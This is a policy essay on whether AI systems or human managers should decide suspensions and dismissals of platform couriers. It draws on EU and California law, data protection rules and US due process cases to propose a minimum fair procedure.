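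A better reply from supporters of AI judgement is that operators can run tests on software that nobody could run on a manager. The operator can submit the same case a hundred times, changing only the courier's name, language or spelling, and count how often the answer changes. It can also publish anonymised decisions with reasons, so that couriers can compare their treatment and see how the standard is applied. Only testing would show whether current models pass. The reply also assumes that the operator will run the tests and act on bad results, and the operator has little incentive to publish embarrassing results unless a law or contract requires it.

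### What the courier has to reveal

A supervisor that responds to circumstances gives workers a reason to disclose them. A courier may lose her platform account if she writes only "a family matter" but keep it if she describes her miscarriage. Even if the software never asks for medical details, couriers may believe that sharing them helps. The company that then holds this information also decides who gets the next job. The EU's ban on inferring a platform worker's health does not remove this pressure, because the worker supplies the facts herself.

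The operator can intrude less on a worker's privacy by asking only for what it needs to know. To excuse two late deliveries, it needs to know that an emergency kept her from working normally and roughly when it happened. It does not need a diagnosis. It can let her black out the rest of a document or send a message from a childminder instead. It can also delete the evidence after checking it and keep the whole exchange away from the system that assigns jobs.

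But every detail the operator chooses not to collect makes the judgement less accurate, and accuracy was the reason for allowing judgement. For brief, common emergencies, a fixed allowance that requires no explanation seems better, since it protects the courier's privacy completely and costs the platform a predictable amount. Individual judgement is easier to justify when an allowance has run out, or when the penalty is so serious that most couriers would rather explain themselves than lose their work.

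### Who answers for mercy

A manager who spares a courier from dismissal risks having to explain to her own boss why she believed a story that turned out to be false. If she refuses, the courier knows who refused and can argue with her. An AI supervisor takes no such risk and cannot be ashamed of a cruel decision. The Conversation's article strongly supports automating personnel decisions, but it ends by asking who was responsible for an automated dismissal and who would defend it before a tribunal. It also describes human contact as essential when someone loses a job.

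Supporters reply that the operator answers for its software as it does for its managers. The operator can name a person responsible for what counts as an excuse and for the system's results, and the courier can bring her complaint against the company. Supporters can add that having human managers guarantees very little, since none of Diallo's several managers could help him.

This reply works well for the policy but less well for the individual refusal. The named person may sincerely defend the standard without having read the courier's message. This matters less when the AI supervisor grants an excuse, because the courier has lost nothing and the operator bears most of the consequences of a mistake. When it refuses one and she loses her income, she can reasonably want somebody to have considered her reasons and to stand by the answer. An operator could let the AI supervisor grant excuses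 on its own but not refuse one on its own if the worker would lose her account. The operator would then excuse some people wrongly, and would have conceded that the most serious decisions belong to a person.

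## The case for requiring a human decision

Some operators may choose to leave their most serious decisions to people. Supporters of a mandatory human decision want the law to require every operator to do this. Software could still recommend a penalty.

### Someone who can answer for it

Answering for a decision means explaining why the penalty seemed right, listening to objections and admitting any mistake. An AI supervisor can write a fluent explanation and even an apology, but nobody can question it under oath or dismiss it for carelessness, and its apology doesn't commit anyone to acting differently.

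On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI researchers at the Vatican that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). A courier who gets only automated replies is in much the same position, even though hardly anyone wants legal personhood for the software that manages couriers.

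If a manager has to decide the courier's case herself, she must look at it first, knowing that she may have to defend the result. The requirement works only if she can change the result in practice. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on California's new law, applies the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" to human reviewers. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A manager who has two minutes per case and sees only the software's summary can be blamed for a decision that the software in effect made.

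### Being judged by another person

Suspending a courier also means judging that her reasons were not good enough. Supporters of a human decision think this judgement should come from someone who knows what it is like to be frightened for a child or to need next week's pay. "Nobody wants to be fired by a machine," said Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind California's law, in the California State Senate's *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on 'robobosses'?* SmarterArticles reports that Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, wanted the law to establish "that bosses should have souls". Leo XIV made the claim that underlies this view when he said that AI systems "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean".

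The courier would lose something if no person had considered her case, even if software and a manager always made the same decision. The argument therefore does not depend on accuracy.

Workers may disagree about how much this is worth. A courier who has had a miscarriage might prefer to tell a program about it than a manager she sees every week, and a manager who never opens her message gives her no recognition. The argument therefore supports a right to be heard by a person more strongly than a requirement that a person make the decision. Workers could be allowed to waive that right, but it would be doubtful whether they did so freely. The European Union raises the same doubt about platform workers' consent to the use of their data in the preamble to its platform work directive, since workers who refuse may lose work.

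### A brake on repeated errors

A manager who misunderstands a rule harms the couriers at one depot, but a faulty software update can suspend couriers in every city overnight. Suppose wrong time stamps push 2,000 couriers over the limit of three late deliveries. If a person had to spend ten minutes on each case, the suspensions would take about 333 hours of work, and somebody would probably notice the pattern after the first few dozen.

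Some evidence suggests that mistaken deactivations are common. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of platform workers in Texas by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. The figures are self-reported, and workers cannot always tell whether software or a person deactivated them. Human Rights Watch (2023) had earlier urged EU lawmakers not to tolerate "opaque and unaccountable technology" that exploits workers.

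The operator could also limit mistaken suspensions without having a person decide every case, by programming the system to stop all suspensions once they reach twice the usual daily number and to alert an engineer. That would probably catch the wrong time stamps sooner than tired reviewers would. But it would miss an error that affects three couriers a week, such as a model misreading messages in an uncommon language. Someone who reads individual cases is more likely to find that kind of error.

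### The view that AI should have no authority over people

When California's governor signed the new law, McNerney said that AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, "not the other way around" (Kobie, 2026, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*). Taken literally, this rules out much more than automated dismissal, because an AI supervisor that assigns shifts, sets the pace of work and issues warnings controls people even if a manager signs every dismissal.

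The best argument for this stronger view is that small decisions shape the larger ones that follow. Suppose the AI supervisor may issue warnings by itself, but a manager must approve a suspension after the third warning. By the time she sees the case, the software has decided which deliveries were late and which excuses to accept. She can reject its recommendation, but she has only its record to judge by. If people are to control who loses work, they also need to control the decisions that lead to a suspension.

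Another argument is that authority involves duties on both sides, and software has no duties to the workers who must obey it. A worker who takes orders from a human manager can make demands in return and tell him to his face that an order is unfair.

A complete ban would be expensive. Many workers already get their schedules from software, and some may prefer this to a manager who gives his friends the best shifts. Supporters of a ban also have to distinguish authority from advice. A navigation app has no authority over a courier who can ignore its directions, but it has some if the platform penalises her for leaving the route. A narrower rule would let the AI supervisor assign work and keep records, but nothing in those records would count against a worker until a person had checked it. Even this rule would cost far more than reviewing only suspensions, because warnings are much more common.

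Leo XIV did not go this far. He called machines tools and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, but he did not mention employment. One can argue that losing a livelihood belongs on the list, but that extends his view. His call for institutions applies more easily to work. He wanted decisions about AI to be open to challenge, with remedies for harm, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

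### Huq's objection

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about public authorities, he considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and the harmful side effects of machine decisions. He finds none sufficient. Human decision-makers also make mistakes and rely on generalisations, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

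The bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports him on accuracy, since most judges who overrode the software did worse than it would have. But calibration requires an outcome to check against. A score is calibrated if, among defendants rated at a 20% risk of missing court, about 20% miss it. An operator could calibrate a forecast of late deliveries in the same way, but not a judgement that a courier deserved her suspension, because no later event can test that judgement.

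Huq's objection is also weaker if the human can only block a penalty. Suppose software recommends 1,000 suspensions, 100 of them undeserved. Reviewers block 40 of the undeserved ones and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 deserved ones. Undue penalties fall from 100 to 60, and undue excuses rise by 90. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, review is worthwhile if an undue penalty does more than 2.25 times (90 ÷ 40) as much harm as an undue excuse. Reviewers who blocked one case in ten at random would also block 90 deserved suspensions but only 10 undeserved ones, so an undue penalty would have to do more than 9 times as much harm.

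So even mediocre reviewers can help when the penalty is severe. But the calculation assumes that the software's recommendations stay the same. An operator that expects people to catch mistakes may let the software recommend suspensions more freely, and wrongful suspensions could then rise. Huq's challenge also remains for anyone who values recognition for its own sake. If human decisions turned out to be less accurate, they would have to say how many extra wrongful suspensions they would accept in return for that recognition.

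### What the EU directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, comes closest to what supporters of a human decision want. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The preamble counts limiting access to assignments as restricting an account, so a platform cannot avoid the rule by leaving the account open and withholding work. The rule probably does not cover ordinary warnings. It applies to self-employed workers as well as employees.

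The worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the training and authority for the task. If the platform suspends her or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. She or her representative can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.

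If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or compensate her if correction is impossible. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or abandoning it. The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the reply to a review request is due. A courier who requests a review ten days after her suspension may get her reply on day 24, ten days after the correction deadline. The directive does not require the platform to restore her account in the meantime, or to give the review to someone who was not involved in the original decision.

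The duty to correct also applies only when rights have been infringed. The preamble's examples are labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection, so a penalty that is merely harsh may not qualify. The provisions on explanation and review exclude "business users" under a separate 2019 regulation, broadly people who offer goods or services to consumers through online marketplaces. There could be disputes over whether this excludes some self-employed drivers, but the requirement of a human decision still protects them.

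Workers must have access to impartial dispute resolution outside the platform, and to compensation. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material, and unions can bring or support cases. Platforms may not punish workers for complaining. Data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, which is the highest limit in EU data protection law.

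Workers can generally enforce a directive against a private company only after their government has written it into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that, shortly before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

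The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Unions worry about the content of the laws as well as the delay. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) told its members to defend the directive's gains against attempts to "hollow them out". The EU's court can fine governments that are late, but a fine would not help a courier in Berlin whose platform suspends her this week.

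### California's corroboration rule

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated decision system. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

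The reviewer may corroborate the system's output with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, or with the same data the system used. A manager could confirm a dismissal for lateness by rereading the log the software used to count late deliveries. She would catch a counting error but might never learn that the worker had a good excuse. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" and also covered deactivation, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature.

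The act does not define "primarily", so an employer might argue that the software's score was only one factor among several. But once the other side has shown that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the act.

Under SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on software to make a decision must send the worker a written notice with the decision. The notice must disclose this reliance, confirm that a human corroborated the result, and name a human she can contact. She can also request a description of the data about her that the system used. The act does not give her an appeal, and it does not require the contact person to reconsider the decision or answer her arguments.

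She cannot sue under the act either, because lawmakers removed a clause that would have let her. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which could help a worker who has just lost her job. But the commissioner would investigate whether the employer followed the act, not whether the worker deserved to be disciplined.

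### Data protection and AI law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly in every member state, including those that missed the directive's deadline. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

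A decision may still fall under the article even if a manager quickly approves it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, would let companies use the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision.

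Britain has already loosened its rules. In February 2026, new provisions from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Companies may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions about a person if they inform her, let her respond, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

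Both regimes are stricter about sensitive information, including health data. Without explicit consent, a company can base a solely automated decision on such data only under narrow conditions tied to a substantial public interest. The odd result is that an AI supervisor that considers workers' explanations can face tighter limits than software that ignores them. A British platform may let a simple counter suspend a courier, provided it offers the safeguards. But if its system reads her message about a child in hospital, the platform will probably need either her explicit consent or a person to make the decision.

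The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers, to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or traits, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Employers must assign trained people with real authority to oversee such systems, and must inform workers before using them. The act also provides a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision, but it does not require a person to make that decision. The duties on employers were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027. The act's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, which has medical and safety exceptions, has applied since February 2025.

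### The courier under each law

Suppose the platform wants to suspend the courier whose child went to hospital. Her rights depend heavily on where she works.

| Law | Must a person decide on the suspension? | What can she demand? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Yes, even if software recommends it | Written reasons, a contact person, and a reply to a review request within two weeks | Four member states met the deadline |
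| GDPR, Article 22 | Not always, but probably if the system uses the hospital information | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if software alone decided | In force |
| UK Act of 2025 | As under the GDPR, but with wider scope for automation | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest, if software alone decided | In force |
| California's SB 947 | A person must corroborate the result if the employer relied primarily on software | A notice and a description of her data, but no appeal | Starts 1 July 2027 |
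| EU AI Act | No, but trained people must oversee the system | An explanation of the system's role | Employers' duties start 2 December 2027 |

In California she would probably have none of these rights, because SB 947 protects employees and the state's Proposition 22 treats most app-based couriers as independent contractors. The laws also differ in which software they cover. The directive and the GDPR apply even to a simple counter, but the AI Act does not cover a program that only applies a rule written by people. SB 947 may not either, since it excludes calculators and databases.

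Even in Italy or Estonia, where the courier's position is strongest, the directive does not settle whether her excuse should count. A manager could read her message, look at the hospital document and suspend her anyway because the platform's rule makes no exception for emergencies. If the manager gave this reason in writing on the day of the suspension and answered the request for review within two weeks, the platform would meet the directive's procedural requirements. The courier would then need some other right, perhaps under national employment law, to get her account back.

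## The case for fair procedure, whoever decides

Advocates of fair procedure want every worker to get notice of the case against her, reasons, a hearing and an independent review, whoever makes the first decision. They would prefer an AI supervisor that tells a courier which deliveries were late, lets her respond and sends her appeal to somebody new over a manager who suspends her without any of these steps.

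The best evidence for this view comes from American due process law. In the leading cases, people made every decision, sometimes several people in turn, and the claimants still had good reason to complain about their treatment.

### A hearing before the money stops

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare payments in New York City. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss it with the recipient before recommending that the payments stop. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not meet him. If the official also agreed, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing afterwards and would get the missed payments if she won.

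By then three officials had considered her case, but the court found the procedure unconstitutional because she had never spoken to the one who made the final decision. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue their case on paper. Someone arguing in writing also cannot respond to whatever the official turns out to care about, and a written statement is a poor basis for judging whether its writer is telling the truth. The caseworker could not speak for a recipient either, because he had usually gathered the evidence against her.

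The hearing had to come before payments stopped because people who qualify for welfare have nothing else to live on while they wait. It could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to question hostile witnesses and bring her own lawyer. The decision-maker had to rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, give reasons, and have taken no part in the decision under review. One claimant, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. He got them back the day after he sued, but nobody had determined whether he was telling the truth.

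Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, many of whom could never repay the money. A platform that keeps a courier's account open during a hearing takes a smaller risk, because it pays her only for the deliveries she makes, though some may be late.

### Three factors

Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out how courts should decide what procedure a case requires. They weigh:

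1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a back condition. A state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then told him why it thought he had recovered and invited more evidence. He disagreed in writing but still lost his benefits. He could have a hearing later, but people in his position waited more than a year for the result.

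The court held that this was enough. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so losing them would usually do less harm than losing welfare. Medical reports decide most disability cases, and doctors can explain themselves on paper. Hearings for everyone would also use up money meant for people who deserved benefits. Powell accepted that honesty matters in some disability cases, but thought procedures should suit typical cases rather than rare exceptions. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost its home and furniture after the payments stopped.

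The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Among people who appealed after an unsuccessful first review, 58.6% won. Of all denials of benefits, appealed or not, 12.2% were reversed. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the first review, which took a median of two months. Without them, the reversal rate was 3.3%. Powell gave these numbers limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misjudged the file. A platform that reports its overturn rate has the same choice of figures, and it can look more careful by dividing by all suspensions instead of only those that workers appealed.

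### A chance to explain before dismissal

The Cleveland Board of Education dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, after discovering his conviction for grand larceny. He had said on his job application that he had never been convicted of a felony. Ohio law allowed the board to dismiss him only for cause and let him appeal afterwards, but nobody asked him for an explanation before dismissing him. On appeal he said he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour, a less serious offence. A referee recommended giving him his job back, but the civil service commission upheld the dismissal.

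In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill*, Justice White (1985) held that before dismissing an employee with this kind of job protection, an employer must explain the charge and its evidence and let the employee respond in person or in writing. The ruling also covered Richard Donnelly, a bus mechanic dismissed for failing an eye test. The commission later reinstated him without back pay, and White thought an earlier hearing might have prevented the mistake.

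White's reasoning applies to extenuating circumstances. Even when the facts are clear, dismissal may not be the right response, and an employee's only real chance to ask for leniency is likely to come before the decision takes effect. There may be no dispute that all four of the courier's deliveries were late, but nobody has yet heard why two of them were. If she explains beforehand, the platform can simply choose a milder response, whereas afterwards someone has to overrule a colleague or admit a mistake.

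This first hearing can be brief. It only has to establish whether there are reasonable grounds for the charge and the proposed penalty, because Ohio offered a full hearing later. If keeping the employee at work would be dangerous, the employer can suspend him with pay. When witnesses seriously disagreed, Justice Thurgood Marshall would also have let employees cross-examine them before their wages stopped.

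### What a hearing should contain

The federal judge Henry Friendly tried to say which parts of a hearing matter most. Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, listed them roughly in order of importance. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics, summarises the list in ten items:

1. an unbiased decision-maker;
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it;
3. a chance to argue against it;
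4. the right to present evidence and call witnesses;
5. the right to know the opposing evidence;
6. the right to cross-examine hostile witnesses;
7. a decision based only on the evidence presented;
8. the chance to have a lawyer;
9. a record of the evidence;
10. written findings and reasons.

Friendly's ranking is useful to an operator that cannot provide every safeguard for every penalty. The operator could leave lawyers out of a dispute over a warning, but leaving out notice would remove one of the most basic safeguards. Written reasons probably deserve a higher place on a platform than Friendly gave them, because a courier who never meets the decision-maker has no other way to learn what to dispute.

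An AI supervisor could provide most of these things at any hour, but it has trouble with the first. The U.S. Supreme Court barred welfare officials from reviewing decisions they had helped to make. A second copy of the same language model has not helped to make the first copy's decision in the ordinary sense, but it will probably repeat the same mistakes. Human reviewers on the platform's payroll may favor the platform's position, especially if their bonuses depend on closing cases quickly. Redish and McCall (2018) argue in *Due Process, Free Expression, and the Administrative State* that adjudicators who belong to an agency start with a preference for its position, and they recommend giving these adjudicators more independence.

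### Why a private platform might follow public rules

None of these rulings binds a private platform, because the constitution's due process clauses restrict governments. Even public employees get the protection that White described only if something such as a statute or contract gives them a claim to keep the job. A courier whose terms let the platform end the arrangement at any time would probably have no such claim, even if a city ran the platform.

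Yeazell (1986) observes in *Fair Hearing* that large institutions often tell people why a decision will go against them and let them respond, even where the constitution does not require it. The reasons for doing so apply to private operators too. A courier needs her income as much as a public employee does, and a platform's records can be as wrong as a school board's.

White added that employers also gain from avoiding mistaken dismissals, since keeping a qualified employee is better than training a new one. A platform gains less if it has many applicants who need little training. Such a platform may adopt fair procedure only if a law, a union or bad publicity pressures it to, and the American cases are then more useful as a model for legislators than as advice to the company.

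Platforms can reply that the courier accepted terms allowing immediate deactivation. One of the Ohio employers similarly argued that the law protecting the jobs also set the procedure for ending them, so employees had to accept both. White rejected this argument because the constitutional guarantee would mean nothing if the government could decide how much procedure was enough. A platform's terms may well be valid in contract law, but his answer is a good reason not to treat them as proof of fairness.

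### A hearing about a secret score

A worker can have a hearing and still be unable to defend herself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the teachers already had the right to hear the evidence for their dismissal, cross-examine witnesses and argue before the school board, but they could not check a computer's calculation.

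From 2011 the district scored many of its teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. The software divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and gave the lowest of five ratings to results below −2. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. About a fifth to a quarter of them left in each of the three years to 2014, far short of the 85% needed to meet that goal.

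SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which never verified the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct a single teacher's score. To do so, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher at −2.01 and another at −1.99 got different ratings, although the expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

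Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. They could question the laboratory's director, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Smith held that the teachers likewise needed a way to test the evidence against them, and he allowed their claim of unfair procedure to continue.

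The district settled in October 2017, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers. The local union's president said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

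If an AI supervisor suspends the courier, she needs the delivery log and messages that the model read, the instructions it followed, and the version of the model that decided her case. A reviewer can then run that version again on the same file. If the developer has withdrawn it, she is in much the same position as the air traffic controllers. Getting the same answer twice would show only that the model is consistent, so the reviewer should also change one fact, such as the time of her hospital message, to see whether the decision changes.

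### When the mistake is in the software

In her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron pointed out that programmers who turn a policy into code have to interpret it, and their interpretation can become a new rule that nobody approved. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing could correct one claimant's result, but the faulty rule would still affect everyone else.

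Citron proposed that automated systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers who rely on a computer's answer explain in detail why. She also argued that the three-factor test should account for the way software repeats its errors, since finding one programming mistake can protect thousands of people. But she still thought it mattered who decides, and wanted people to keep the decisions that call for discretion. She was writing about software that followed explicit rules, so her reasons apply less directly to a language model that can read an explanation.

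In their 2021 article *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people need an individual right to challenge decisions as well as checks on the whole system. They distinguish versions of this right by how precisely the law prescribes the procedure and by whether it also gives people substantive rights. A platform could satisfy a vague right to "contest" with a web form, whereas a precise rule could state who must answer the courier, by when and with what evidence. If she has no right to be excused for a family emergency, she may still just get a prompt refusal, as she might under the EU directive.

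*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) applies similar concerns to the AI systems that American government agencies now use. Someone who loses a benefits claim often gets only a form letter that does not make clear why she lost or what evidence would help. A language model could cheaply tell her both and guide her through an appeal. But Caputo warns that the explanation must give the actual reasons, not a justification "designed to discourage appeals". He adds that letters written by officials have the same problem, because outsiders cannot see how officials reason either.

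A platform could discourage the courier from appealing without telling her anything false, by writing that it had considered her circumstances carefully and that most appeals on this ground fail. A more honest message would list the four deliveries, explain that the platform had disregarded her hospital message because no document came with it, and tell her that a text from the childminder would be enough. An operator can check for discouraging messages by reviewing a random sample of cases in which workers did not appeal. If many of those workers would have won, its explanations are probably discouraging appeals.

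Caputo also wants agencies to keep a record of each AI system's purpose, data, test results and changes, and of who is responsible for it. Agencies would have to give notice of any update that significantly changes results, because it would in effect change the agency's rule. Suppose the courier's platform installs a new model that accepts 40% of undocumented excuses, when the old model accepted 60% of similar excuses. The written policy is the same, but couriers are now held to a stricter standard and should be told.

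His most debatable proposal is that courts should presume the technical side of an agency's decision is reasonable if the system has passed a proper independent audit. Claimants could still win by identifying a specific flaw. This presumption is sensible for a court that cannot evaluate a model itself, but a system that is right in 98% of cases may still be wrong about this courier, and she is unlikely to have the money or expertise to find the flaw. She therefore still needs a chance to dispute the facts of her own case, even if the system has passed an audit.

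### Whether people care who hears them

Experiments partly support the advocates of fair procedure. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two in which participants read about legal proceedings and rated their fairness. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected got a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret. Participants rated human judges as fairer, but a hearing and an interpretable decision raised the ratings of AI proceedings and could offset some or perhaps all of the difference.

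This offset matters when the choice is between an AI system that offers a hearing and a human who does not, as it may be on a large platform. If both could offer one, the results would give the operator no reason to prefer the AI system.

In their 2022 study *What's the Appeal?*, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked how people would want an algorithm's decision reviewed. Participants repeatedly chose between review processes that differed in who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a separate survey, people rated human review with participation as the fairest process.

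This is evidence that people care at least somewhat about who decides, at least on appeal. Some participants preferred a human because they wanted dignity and a reviewer who would fully understand their situation, while others expected a human to be more likely to rule in their favour. An operator should take the first kind of reason seriously, but the second is a prediction that could be wrong. Both studies also measured reactions to imagined cases, and someone who has really lost her income may care more about getting it back than about who decides her appeal.

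### A minimum procedure for the courier

Powell's three factors can apply to the courier, with the platform's interests in place of the government's. The strength of her interest depends on the penalty. A warning has no immediate effect on her income, a suspension stops it for a while, and a dismissal ends it. If she has no savings, a suspension puts her in a position close to that of the New York welfare recipients. Some couriers can switch to another app the same evening, but the platform usually does not know which ones can.

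On the risk of error, her case combines features of the welfare and disability cases. She can dispute time stamps in writing, as a disability claimant can dispute medical reports. But deciding whether she was at the hospital depends partly on judging her honesty, which is hard to do from a written form. She needs to be able to find out what the decision-maker doubts and respond to it, by voice if she writes badly.

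The third factor has changed most since 1976. Powell had to consider the cost of thousands of hearings, each run by a person, whereas a language model can conduct a first exchange very cheaply. A platform with access to one will find it hard to cite expense as a reason for not hearing the courier before suspending her. Independent review by a person remains expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for the penalties that harm workers most.

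The platform must also decide whether to suspend her while it reviews her case. Suppose she earns €500 a week and a review takes two weeks. Suspending her immediately would cost her €1,000, which she would recover only if she won and received back pay. Letting her work might lead to three more late deliveries, with refunds of perhaps €15 each. For lateness, the platform should let her keep working until it decides. If a customer has accused her of assault, it should suspend her at once and pay her average earnings until it decides, following White's suggestion of suspension with pay.

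These considerations lead to the following minimum procedure. The time limits are matters of judgement, although the seven days for dismissal match New York's notice period, which the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule too short in general.

| Penalty | Before it takes effect | While the case is open | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice listing the deliveries counted and the rule applied | Nothing changes for her | She can add her side to the record, and dispute the warning again if the platform later relies on it |
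| Suspension | Notice, the evidence and a two-way exchange, with three days to respond | She keeps working, or gets average earnings if there is a real danger | Written reasons, and review within a week by someone who took no part in the decision |
| Dismissal | The same, with seven days to respond, the full file and help from a representative | The same | Written reasons and a full hearing before a reviewer independent of her managers, with her account and lost earnings restored if she wins |

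Warnings need little procedure at first because they do no immediate harm. But a courier may not bother to dispute one until the platform uses it to justify a suspension, so she should still be able to dispute it then.

American practice gives some support for treating suspension as a serious penalty. *Loudermill*, a guidance page from Western Connecticut State University, gives staff the right to notice, evidence and a response before dismissal, demotion or unpaid suspension, wherever the employer needs just cause.

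White accepted a brief hearing before dismissal only on the understanding that a thorough one would follow. To treat the courier fairly, an operator that offers no later hearing would have to let her call witnesses and question the evidence in full before closing her account.

The table doesn't specify whether a person or an AI system makes the first decision, although the EU directive requires a person to decide on suspensions and dismissals. Having a person review the decision is the simplest way to avoid repeating the model's errors. A different AI system might also work if the operator had shown that the two systems rarely fail on the same cases, but the Lyons study suggests many workers would still want a human reviewer.

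### Fair treatment under an unfair rule

Suppose the platform follows this procedure perfectly and still applies its limit of three late deliveries in 30 days. A careful courier who makes 300 deliveries a month, and is late at random for one in every hundred, has about a 58% chance of reaching the limit in any given month. An equally careful colleague who makes 60 deliveries has about a 2% chance. The full-time courier can see all the evidence, have a patient hearing and get an honest review, but she will still be punished for working more, because everyone will correctly conclude that she was late three times.

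Good procedure could even make this harder to change. The robot-court experiments suggest that people think better of a process that includes a hearing, and an operator could use that effect to make couriers accept penalties they ought to resist. The operator could also cite thousands of properly conducted reviews as evidence that its system is fair, even though no reviewer had questioned the limit.

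Advocates can reply that fair procedure includes a way to challenge the rule. The platform could publish how often each rule leads to suspension at different workloads, require reviewers to report rules that produce bad results, and let couriers' representatives seek a change on behalf of everyone affected. The platform would then probably replace the limit of three with one based on the share of deliveries that are late. But advocates would then be making a claim about who should have a say in the rules, which goes beyond notice and hearings.

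The Houston case supports both sides. Smith rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that may achieve little. The teachers' complaint about procedure still ended score-based dismissals, but only because nobody would let them examine the calculation. If SAS had been willing to publish its formula and data, the district could have kept dismissing teachers over the same scores.

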